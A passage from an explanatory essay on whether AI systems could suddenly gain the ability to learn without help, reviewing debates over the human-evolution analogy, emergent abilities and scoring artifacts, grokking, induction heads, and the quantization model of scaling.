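Another reply attributes most of the difference to culture. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that animals learn a great deal during their lives but lose nearly all of it when they die. Only genes carry information to the next generation, and they change slowly. Humans got around this limit by teaching each other.

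Pope roughly estimates how much this matters. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times as fast as it does through genes. The numbers are guesses, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if they were badly wrong. Human abilities could rise sharply once culture began to accumulate, even if individual brains were improving smoothly.

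Pope argues that AI developers do not have this much discarded learning to use, because they put most of their computation into training one large model. He doubts that OpenAI spent as much computation on tuning the design of GPT-4 as on the final training run, whereas in evolution the amount of learning within lifetimes exceeds the genetic search by billions to one. Language models also train on text, so they begin with much of what human culture has accumulated, and on this view AI has already had its version of the human jump.

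Research on cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it inherits, supports Pope's emphasis on culture but suggests that his account of evolutionary history is too simple. Stout and Hecht (2017) report that many animals reliably pass on behavioural traditions, so not everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Researchers disagree about whether any of these traditions are cumulative, but none comes close to human culture in scale or complexity. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit also criticises Pope's account as misleading.

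Stout and Hecht describe the "individual cognition" view that humans have more complex cultures mainly because individuals became more intelligent. Others emphasize humans' unusual ability to learn from one another. There is evidence for both. Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, were making stone tools 2.6 million years ago, when their anatomy was still archaic. Modern apes can't learn to strike flakes from a stone in the same deliberate way even with intensive coaching, according to Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution*, so the learner's own abilities evidently matter too.

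But individual ability can't explain the timing of science and industry. Farming is about 10,000 years old and industry about 200, and people had brains much like ours long before either. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do and left no science. Whatever changed in the brain, people took a very long time to build up the knowledge that now makes the difference between humans and chimpanzees look so large.

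Culture could also have had its own threshold. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately learners copy a skill. If each learner copies it correctly with probability p, the expected length of a chain of learners is 1/(1 − p). Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the length from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% gives 100. Steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore rapidly increase how long knowledge survives. As in janus's 100-step task, which has similar mathematics, nothing inside the learner has to change abruptly.

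Pope concludes that nobody should cite human evolution when forecasting AI, because we understand what caused the human jump and AI development lacks that cause. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. Pope's rule is reasonable when the cause is known. The disputes over culture suggest that the cause of the human jump is only partly known, so the comparison deserves a little weight.

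### Learning without a teacher

Pope's argument about evolution does not rule out the change that the threshold hypothesis predicts. He thinks AI could still advance very quickly if systems contributed enough to AI research, or if they sought out new training data that gave them useful abilities. An AI system might, for example, run its own biological experiments to get better at bioengineering. That comes close to acquiring new capabilities on its own, although Pope expects the gains to be smaller and less general than those humans got from culture.

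Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) and argued that Pope had explained only part of human progress, which requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models absorb and produce ideas in enormous quantities, which is the part Pope's argument covers. Byrnes thinks the larger change would come when AI systems could also judge their ideas and build on the good ones indefinitely.

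Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could improve in a similar way because the rules of chess determine who wins. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide similar feedback by testing whether a proof is valid. But humans built up mathematics without proof checkers, by developing a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together. Byrnes calls this discernment, and argues that it also guides people in law, business and military strategy, where there is no perfect external check.

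Byrnes disagrees most with Pope about the role of fresh data, which in Pope's example is the main thing an AI system would need to go beyond human knowledge. Byrnes replies that some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of experimentation, because they have better ideas about what to measure and what the results mean. A system with good discernment might learn a lot from papers already published.

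Byrnes judged that the models publicly available when he wrote did not combine all three parts to any significant degree. They could often assess whether an idea made sense, but a correction made in one conversation did not carry over to the next. In this respect, a deployed model resembles the animals in Pope's account. Fixing this would remove a bottleneck like the one Pope thinks culture removed for humans, but the gain might be much smaller because training has already given the model most of its knowledge.

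### What the comparison can support

We can't tell from human evolution how often brains like those of early humans would have led to science, because it is a single case and we would not be here to discuss it if it had gone otherwise. We also can't isolate the effect of brain size, because brain organisation, language and population changed along with it.

The comparison also lacks a clear timescale. Our ancestors went through about 250,000 generations in five million years, assuming 20 years per generation. Soares compares training to natural selection, with the trained model corresponding to a human, while Pope compares it to what one animal learns in its lifetime. Depending on which analogy we use, a change that was sudden on the scale of evolution could happen within a single training run or over a long series of models.

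Humans show that open-ended learning is possible, and that a system can get there without an astronomical increase in hardware. Humanity also meets the four tests set out earlier, because its learning is general, self-directed and lasting, and each discovery can make others easier. But much of the retention and compounding happens outside any single brain, in books, schools and institutions. The human case therefore supports the idea of a threshold for a model with a scaffold, or for a community of AI systems, at least as well as it supports one inside a single model.

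The difference between apes and humans gives almost no support to the claim that a model that can do enough tasks will become able to learn the rest. As Yudkowsky notes, human brains evolved to deal with problems like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people. Brains of the same kind later designed nuclear power plants, so humans did not need to be competent at most of what we do today before they could learn it. Language models, by contrast, acquired a huge range of knowledge before they could reliably add to it themselves. If humans are a guide, the threshold does not depend on how many tasks a model can already do.

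## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

GPT-3's abrupt improvement at arithmetic was one of many. By 2022 researchers had reported dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and a larger one did well. People who expected a threshold took these reports as evidence for it. Critics replied that most of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests.

### The 2022 list

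In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Scores stay near chance until models reach some critical scale, then rise well above chance, a pattern they compared to a phase transition. Their main examples came from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

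One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Scores stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than random guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

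The most instructive case was Word in Context, a test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had done no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read in both. PaLM kept the one-directional design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so a larger model could improve on the test without the change they had suggested.

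The blogger aog, who had argued against the idea that AI would suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence, thought the paper was strong evidence of surprising jumps but did not settle that debate.

### How all-or-nothing scoring sharpens a curve

Suppose a task takes n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole task with probability

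p^n.

This is the formula behind janus's example of a 100-step task, from the comments on nostalgebraist's essay. Shorter and longer tasks follow the same pattern:

| Success on each step | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used the same formula to argue that the scoring rule creates the apparent jump in ability. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of getting a token right, p = e^(−loss), rises smoothly too. But if a test gives credit only when all n tokens of an answer are right, the expected score is p^n, which for long answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A graded measure improves in step with p. The number of wrong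 tokens, for example, averages about n(1 − p). The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admitted is false, but they found that it matched the published curves well enough.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how the ability is measured. They had four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, the share of completely correct answers rose sharply at the largest size. When the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual. They also gave the models many more problems and found that the smaller models had been getting a few right, too few for a short test to detect.

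Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, the large collection of tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Emergent abilities had appeared under only 4 of its 39 preferred scoring rules, and 2 of those rules accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One requires an exact match with the correct answer. The other gives full credit if the model rates the correct option as the most likely and none otherwise. They also made networks that process images appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

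Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact matching could disguise steady progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss was already improving in models that still scored at chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because many of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice tasks. The formula p^n can't explain those jumps, because picking an option doesn't require getting a series of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed them to the second scoring rule. Under that rule, the correct option can gain probability for a long time but earns no credit until it overtakes the others.

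### Was the improvement underneath gradual?

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of the sums right. The negative logarithm of each score gives the loss for the whole answer, which was 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. Over both intervals, each doubling of the parameters multiplied this loss by between 0.5 and 0.6. The jump from 8% to 80% therefore continued a trend that had begun in the smaller models, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

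All-or-nothing scoring can explain the shape of the curve, but not why GPT-3 improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the parameters cuts the average loss on text by about 5%. If the loss on sums had fallen at that rate, the largest model would have got only about 13% of them right. This is only an estimate, based on three models and rounded scores, but the two rates are too far apart for rounding to matter.

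Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor way to measure arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is true, but Schaeffer and colleagues only needed to show that something was improving gradually before the scores rose. A more serious problem is that a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, showed sharp jumps even under measures that give partial credit. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes, Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be real.

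### When only finished tasks count

The jump can matter even when the scoring rule creates it. Someone who needs a working program or a valid proof gets little from a model that makes a fatal mistake in nearly every attempt, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure for them. A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 0.9 to 0.99 goes from useless to useful for that person, although nothing inside it changed abruptly.

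janus had seen something similar in practice. In experiments with collaborators, larger models were dramatically better at solving mathematics problems in several steps, while their accuracy at solving them in one step rose more continuously. janus expected the same of techniques that amplify a model by building a larger system around it. Such a technique would fail while the model was too unreliable, and then suddenly work after another tenfold increase in scale.

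nostalgebraist replied that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps, one for each token, and yet its quality had improved smoothly. One odd word does not ruin a paragraph, and even small models choose acceptable words nearly all the time. The formula produces a jump only while p is passing through a certain range. Below that range the model almost always fails, and above it the model already succeeds. nostalgebraist agreed that every task with many steps must pass through the range somewhere.

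Under the formula p^n, a model's loss per step has to fall by a factor of about 22 for it to go from completing 10% of its attempts to completing 90%, however many steps the task has. That would take roughly 30 to 50 times as many parameters at the rate GPT-3 improved at addition, but more than 10^17 times as many at the rate for average text. The formula therefore produces a sudden change only if the model is also improving quickly at that particular kind of step.

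Models also become able to complete longer tasks later than shorter ones. As the table shows, cutting the error rate on each step to a tenth lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. A model that keeps improving would therefore cross a series of thresholds, each for longer tasks, rather than a single threshold for all tasks.

### Plotting ability against loss

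The number of parameters is a crude measure of how much a model has learned. Meta's later model LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters, after training on more text. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted scores against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. In the main experiment, they followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training on up to 3 trillion tokens. Models of different sizes got about the same scores when they had the same loss.

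On eight of the tests, including ones on factual questions and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four tests were MMLU, a similar Chinese set of exams called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. The 2.2 figure applies only to this collection of text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

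Du and colleagues checked whether graded scoring would remove the threshold on the two exams. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that is confidently wrong scores worse than that, so it can improve just by becoming less confident. This matters because Schaeffer and colleagues had relied on the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

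The result is good evidence that some thresholds do not come from the scoring rule, with two reservations. Du and colleagues did not apply graded measures to the word problems, which require a chain of reasoning to an exact answer, so p^n could still explain the threshold there. On MMLU, a model has to learn how to answer a multiple-choice question before it can show what it knows. This may contribute to the MMLU threshold but cannot fully explain it, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, showed no threshold.

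Even after the loss fell below 2.2, the scores climbed gradually, more like cooling iron becoming magnetised than water freezing. Loss also does not determine everything a model can do. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but had dramatically different abilities. Du and colleagues said there was no guarantee that larger models would pass further thresholds of this kind.

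### Training the same model again

Nearly all of these curves come from one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly. But each training run depends partly on chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the model's initial weights and the order in which it sees its data.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the random seed by training small networks to add long numbers, with 200 different seeds at each network size. The networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose fairly steadily, but the most common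 result jumped from failure to success.

On the same task and with the same data, Zhao and colleagues saw smooth improvement with some random seeds and a sudden breakthrough with others. Someone who trains one network at each size could therefore get either kind of curve. The average over seeds can look smooth even when almost no individual network performs near the average.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a graded measure, so the scoring rule did not create the groups. They also found one abrupt change in the whole population. Networks with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers. But most runs did not succeed until the networks were even larger, so the size at which a single curve jumps can be well above the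 smallest size at which a network can learn the skill.

Training full language models hundreds of times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took a model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training it with 80 random seeds on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Most runs scored close to zero when MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture. The runs split into two groups at 10%, and above 20% every run did about as well as guessing or better. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached that level at 10%. The two groups differed mostly in whether the model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer at all, which is a much smaller achievement than passing an exam.

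Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed individual Pythia language models through training, using sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence of digits that had begun to repeat. The probability it gave to the correct digit stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, and larger models generally learned it earlier.

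Because that probability is a graded measure, this is a sudden change in what the network can do. It coincided with a change in which earlier tokens the network used to make its prediction. But it happened during the training of a single network, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Larger networks were more likely to learn the skill and learned it earlier, but there was no fixed point at which it had to appear.

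### Where the dispute stands

Recent surveys have not reached a consensus. Berti and colleagues give more weight to the evidence that some jumps remain under graded scoring. Besides Du and Zhao, they cite Gu and colleagues, who trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. The models abruptly began to learn the facts in the biographies as model size or the share of biographies increased, and this change also appeared in the loss.

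They also describe a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transitions in two public collections of test results, one covering 1,186 models and the other 4,569. On all twelve tests, ability changed gradually with size, and on some it eventually stopped improving or declined. This is strong evidence against a universal size at which models become capable. It is weaker evidence about any one model family, because the models came from many developers who used different data and methods. If each family had a sharp threshold at a different size, the combined curve could still be smooth.

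*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of interpretability research, accepts that individual abilities can change sharply while the average loss falls smoothly. But it uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, abrupt or not, and adds that behaviour and internal structure need not change at the same time. Berti and colleagues now favour the test that Krakauer and colleagues proposed, which requires a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the new ability. Researchers have not applied that test to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

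### From single skills to learning in general

None of these researchers tested whether a model could learn something new without help. People chose the tasks and supplied the training data, so even the sharpest jump the researchers found was a gain in a particular skill.

If models had suddenly gained a general ability to learn, many unrelated skills should have improved at the same model size. But the thresholds in the 2022 list range from 40 million parameters, where writing out the working began to help models add eight-digit numbers, to 540 billion for Word in Context. The shared threshold that Du and colleagues found looks like stronger evidence of a general ability, but it covered only exams and word problems, each in two languages. Their models had also learned all of these skills from the same pretraining, with no sign that one skill had enabled them to learn another.

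The p^n formula gives the threshold hypothesis better support. If a system gets through each of the five stages of a learning loop half the time, it completes the loop about 3% of the time. At 90% per stage, it completes the loop 59% of the time. Ordinary progress on each stage could therefore make unaided learning practical over a fairly short period, without the model gaining any new faculty.

But if the system cannot do one of the stages at all, the product is zero. A model with frozen weights and no lasting notes can't store what it learns, so getting better at the other four stages won't help. The sudden change would come when engineers added the missing stage, which could happen at almost any scale.

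If learning to learn depends on the random seed, as adding long numbers does, a model might acquire it in one training run but not in another run of the same design. A developer who trains a single large model and finds the ability missing could not tell whether the design or an unlucky seed was responsible. Zhao and Baherwani worked with small models and narrow skills, so nobody knows whether an ability as general as learning to learn also varies between runs. Finding out would require plotting, for models of each size, how much human help they need to learn an unfamiliar task and how much of the task they can still do afterwards.

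## What changes inside a network when it gains a skill?

Test scores alone can't show whether a network has found a new method or become more reliable at an old one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by using the network's weights and internal activity to work out what calculation it performs. In a few simple cases, they have followed a skill from its first traces to mastery, including one skill that is itself a way of learning.

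### Induction heads

GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers contain attention heads. For each token, an attention head brings forward information from some of the earlier tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a circuit (a group of components that do one job together) made of two attention heads in different layers.

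In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the name "Dursleys" takes three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has already appeared once and the model has just read "D" and "urs" again. The first of the circuit's two attention heads has added to every token a record of the token before it, so the earlier "leys" is marked as having come after "urs". The second head, called the induction head, finds this "leys" because its record matches the token the model has just read, and raises the probability that "leys" comes next. In general, if B came after A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B when A appears again. This works even for random tokens, so the model need not have seen the pair in training.

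Olsson and colleagues saved copies of 34 transformers during training and measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This difference shows how much a model gains from the additional text. It started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came 1–2% of the way through training. The change caused a visible bump in the average loss, whereas most new skills, such as arithmetic, would affect it far too little to see.

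The new circuit also caused some mistakes. After it formed, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appeared in the passage, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

There is good evidence that the circuit causes the improvement in small models. A one-layer network can't build the circuit, and one-layer networks never gained much from longer passages. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single head could do both jobs, one-layer networks improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. Disabling the induction heads in small networks made only of attention layers removed almost all of the benefit. Olsson and colleagues did not run that test on their large models, of up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence there is mostly that the circuit and the improvement appear together. Other circuits that need two layers might form at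 the same time. But some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also did more abstract tasks, such as finding the matching word in a translation.

This is the best evidence that a general way of learning can switch on abruptly, but it doesn't fit the threshold hypothesis well. The switch happened early in training in every model with more than one layer, including tiny ones that could do little else, so it didn't depend on covering many tasks. The gain was also about the same size in large and small models. GPT-3 used examples much better than smaller models did, so that improvement must have come from something this measure doesn't capture, or from better knowledge for the circuit to work with.

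### Mastery long after memorisation

A sudden improvement in a network's answers can also come at the end of a gradual change inside it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of results and tested them on the rest. Many of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to learn from the training examples how the numbers were related. One network, trained on half of the table for division on a 97-hour clock, got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving new ones until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to master them. Power and colleagues named this delayed success "grokking".

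Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer did addition on a 113-hour clock. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They found that the network treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

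Here w = 2πk/113, and k is the number of times the 113 numbers wrap around the circle. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct. If k were 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. But the network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

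Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured the loss once using only the five frequencies and once with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised sums and did not use the method. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on the method, while its loss on new sums stayed flat. That loss fell suddenly only in the last phase, which ended at about epoch 14,000.

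By then the circuit was already in place, but the memorised answers still interfered with it. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, cleared out these answers because the circuit could solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation needed. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never generalised.

Progress was gradual and measurable, but nobody could have used these measures to forecast the jump. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for, and they had no way to predict the jump's timing. A measure designed for one circuit may also miss another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same sums.

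The long delay depends on the conditions of training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, performance on the training sums and on new ones improved together, though still sharply. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks that went through their training data only once and did not memorise it first. These networks gradually built internal features that had no visible effect, then suddenly mastered the whole task. This result is probably a better guide to language models, which see much of their training text only once or a few times.

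### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

If skills arrive in jumps, why does the average loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve is the sum of a huge number of small jumps. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given unit or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently used units first. The frequencies follow a power law, so that a randomly chosen piece of text calls for the k-th most common skill with probability

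p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each piece of text calls for just one skill, and that the loss on it is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

The sum in the middle is the share of text that requires a skill the model still lacks. The terms k^−(α+1) beyond the n-th sum to a value proportional to n^−α, so the loss above the minimum a falls as a power law in n.

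To see how this hides the jumps, take α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1:

| Skills learned | Share of text that calls for the latest skill | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.0061 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.00061 |

When the model learns its hundredth skill, the loss on text that requires that skill drops at once from 1 to 0, but the average loss falls by only 0.00006, which is too small to notice on a graph.

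Rarer skills also take more data. If a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill, it has to train on about 16,000 pieces of text to learn the tenth skill and 1.6 million to learn the hundredth. Michaud and colleagues assumed rather than found that skills are independent, so in their theory learning one skill never makes the next one easier. The threshold hypothesis depends on the opposite assumption, that skills compound.

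They first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data has this structure.

The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting a token of the second kind takes several skills. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they trained only one model of each size. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions by which part of the network each seemed to use. One group involved continuing a numbered sequence.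 The loss curve implied that the group sizes should fall with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

Later work has kept the idea of discrete skills but questioned the rest of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. It proposes an alternative "domino" model, in which learning one skill triggers learning of the next. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites other evidence that skills depend on one another, including a study of language models that learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the original theory to explain why a larger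 model helps less when there is little new text to train on. In that theory, either too few parameters or too little data can limit the number of skills a model learns.

### Combining skills

Michaud and colleagues assumed in their calculation that each piece of text involves a single skill. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal instead assumed that understanding a passage takes several skills at once. They concluded that a tenfold increase in scale roughly doubles the number of skills a model can combine.

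Arora and Goyal's argument starts from scaling laws that include an irreducible minimum loss. Under the law they use, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the loss above that minimum. They assume that a model's mistakes on questions about a passage fall in proportion to this excess loss. A task that combines two passages draws on twice as many skills and offers twice as many chances to go wrong, but the larger model makes about half as many mistakes on each passage. It should therefore do about as well on the pair as the smaller model did on one passage.

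Combining basic skills could explain how a model does things that nobody has shown it. A thousand basic skills can form about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion sets of four, and the training text can't include all of these combinations. A model that is competent at most sets of four therefore can't have memorised each one.

The result also assumes that each passage draws its skills at random from a common pool. But in real text, the skills needed for a legal contract tend to occur together and seldom occur with those needed for a sonnet. Average loss can also fall without a matching gain in the skills that matter for reasoning.

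Even if all its assumptions hold, the theory implies no threshold. A model that can combine two skills would need to be ten times larger, with ten times the data, to combine four, and a thousand times larger to combine sixteen. It would become more versatile steadily, but only with large increases in scale. The theory also takes the list of basic skills as given, so it does not describe a model that adds to the list on its own.

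### Supplying the missing attention pattern

Frequency alone can't explain when a skill appears. Baherwani and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on the same text and found that the random seed affected when they learned to repeat a sequence of digits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise explains the features behind clock arithmetic by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of the network that happen to start with an advantage outcompete the others.

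Baherwani and colleagues argue that the hard part of gaining a skill is learning which tokens to attend to. To test this, they took the last saved copy of a model that lacked a skill and the next copy, which had it. They ran the earlier copy with the attention patterns of up to 16 heads replaced by those from the later copy, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In the digit task, these included one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the token to copy, much like the two parts of an induction circuit.

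The results were similar for other simple skills, such as identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. But the method draws out a skill only slightly before it would otherwise appear. The saved copies of the model were typically 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000 steps, and the attention patterns had to come from a model that already had the skill.

The team then trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the right attention pattern in advance. In one task, each output depended on 8 of 16 input digits. The network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct digits. In another task, lengthening the input turned smooth learning into a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss, even though the rule stayed the same.

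This may explain why larger models gain skills earlier. Adding attention heads improved performance on both artificial tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so having more heads makes it more likely that one will find it. The type of network also mattered. An MLP-Mixer learned the digit task about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the other task. The scale at which a skill appears therefore depends partly on the network's design, and a new design could raise or lower it substantially.

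### Could learning itself switch on?

None of these theories predicts a point at which a network becomes able to learn everything else. They do suggest why in-context learning came so early. Training builds whatever lowers the loss most, and text is full of repetition, so a circuit that exploits repetition lowers the loss on almost all text.

The other stages of a learning loop have no such advantage in pretraining. Noticing its weaknesses or choosing what to practise would rarely help a network predict the next word of someone else's text, and remembering a lesson until next week would not help at all. If the quantization model is roughly right, a network would learn these abilities very late or never. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could change the order in which networks learn skills, because the reward there may depend on these steps.

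A cascade also remains possible. The quantization model excludes one only because it treats skills as independent. If many skills depended on the same missing component, as the domino account would allow, a network that acquired it could gain all of them within a short time. In-context learning, a possible candidate for such a component, seems to develop in stages itself. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes small transformers that first learned to predict from how often each token had occurred in the input, and only later switched rapidly to using pairs of tokens. The simpler method appeared to delay the better one. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, a network had to infer its task from examples, and this ability emerged in several phases, with a different circuit forming in each.

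## How could many separate skills add up to learning without help?

Learning one skill can lead to a cascade of others only if it makes them easier to learn. For the threshold hypothesis to hold, the system must also do the parts of learning that teachers and engineers do now.

Imagine a model that has to write programs in a company's in-house programming language. The language has no manual and never appeared in the model's training text. The model has some old programs to read and an interpreter, which is the program that runs the code. To learn the language without help, it has to get through every step of a learning loop:

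| Step | In the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a gap | See that its programs fail because it doesn't know the language | It treats each failure as a typing slip |
| Choose a goal | Learn how lists work before writing a whole application | It studies a feature it will never need |
| Find or make practice | Write short programs that each test one feature | The exercises cover only what it already knows |
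| Attempt | Predict what a program will print, then run it | It can't write a program that runs at all |
| Verify | Compare the output with the prediction | The program runs but does the wrong thing, and the model misses this |
| Store | Write down the rule, or train on the examples | The lesson disappears when the session ends |
| Reuse | Find the rule next week and apply it to something new | The note exists, but the model never looks it up |

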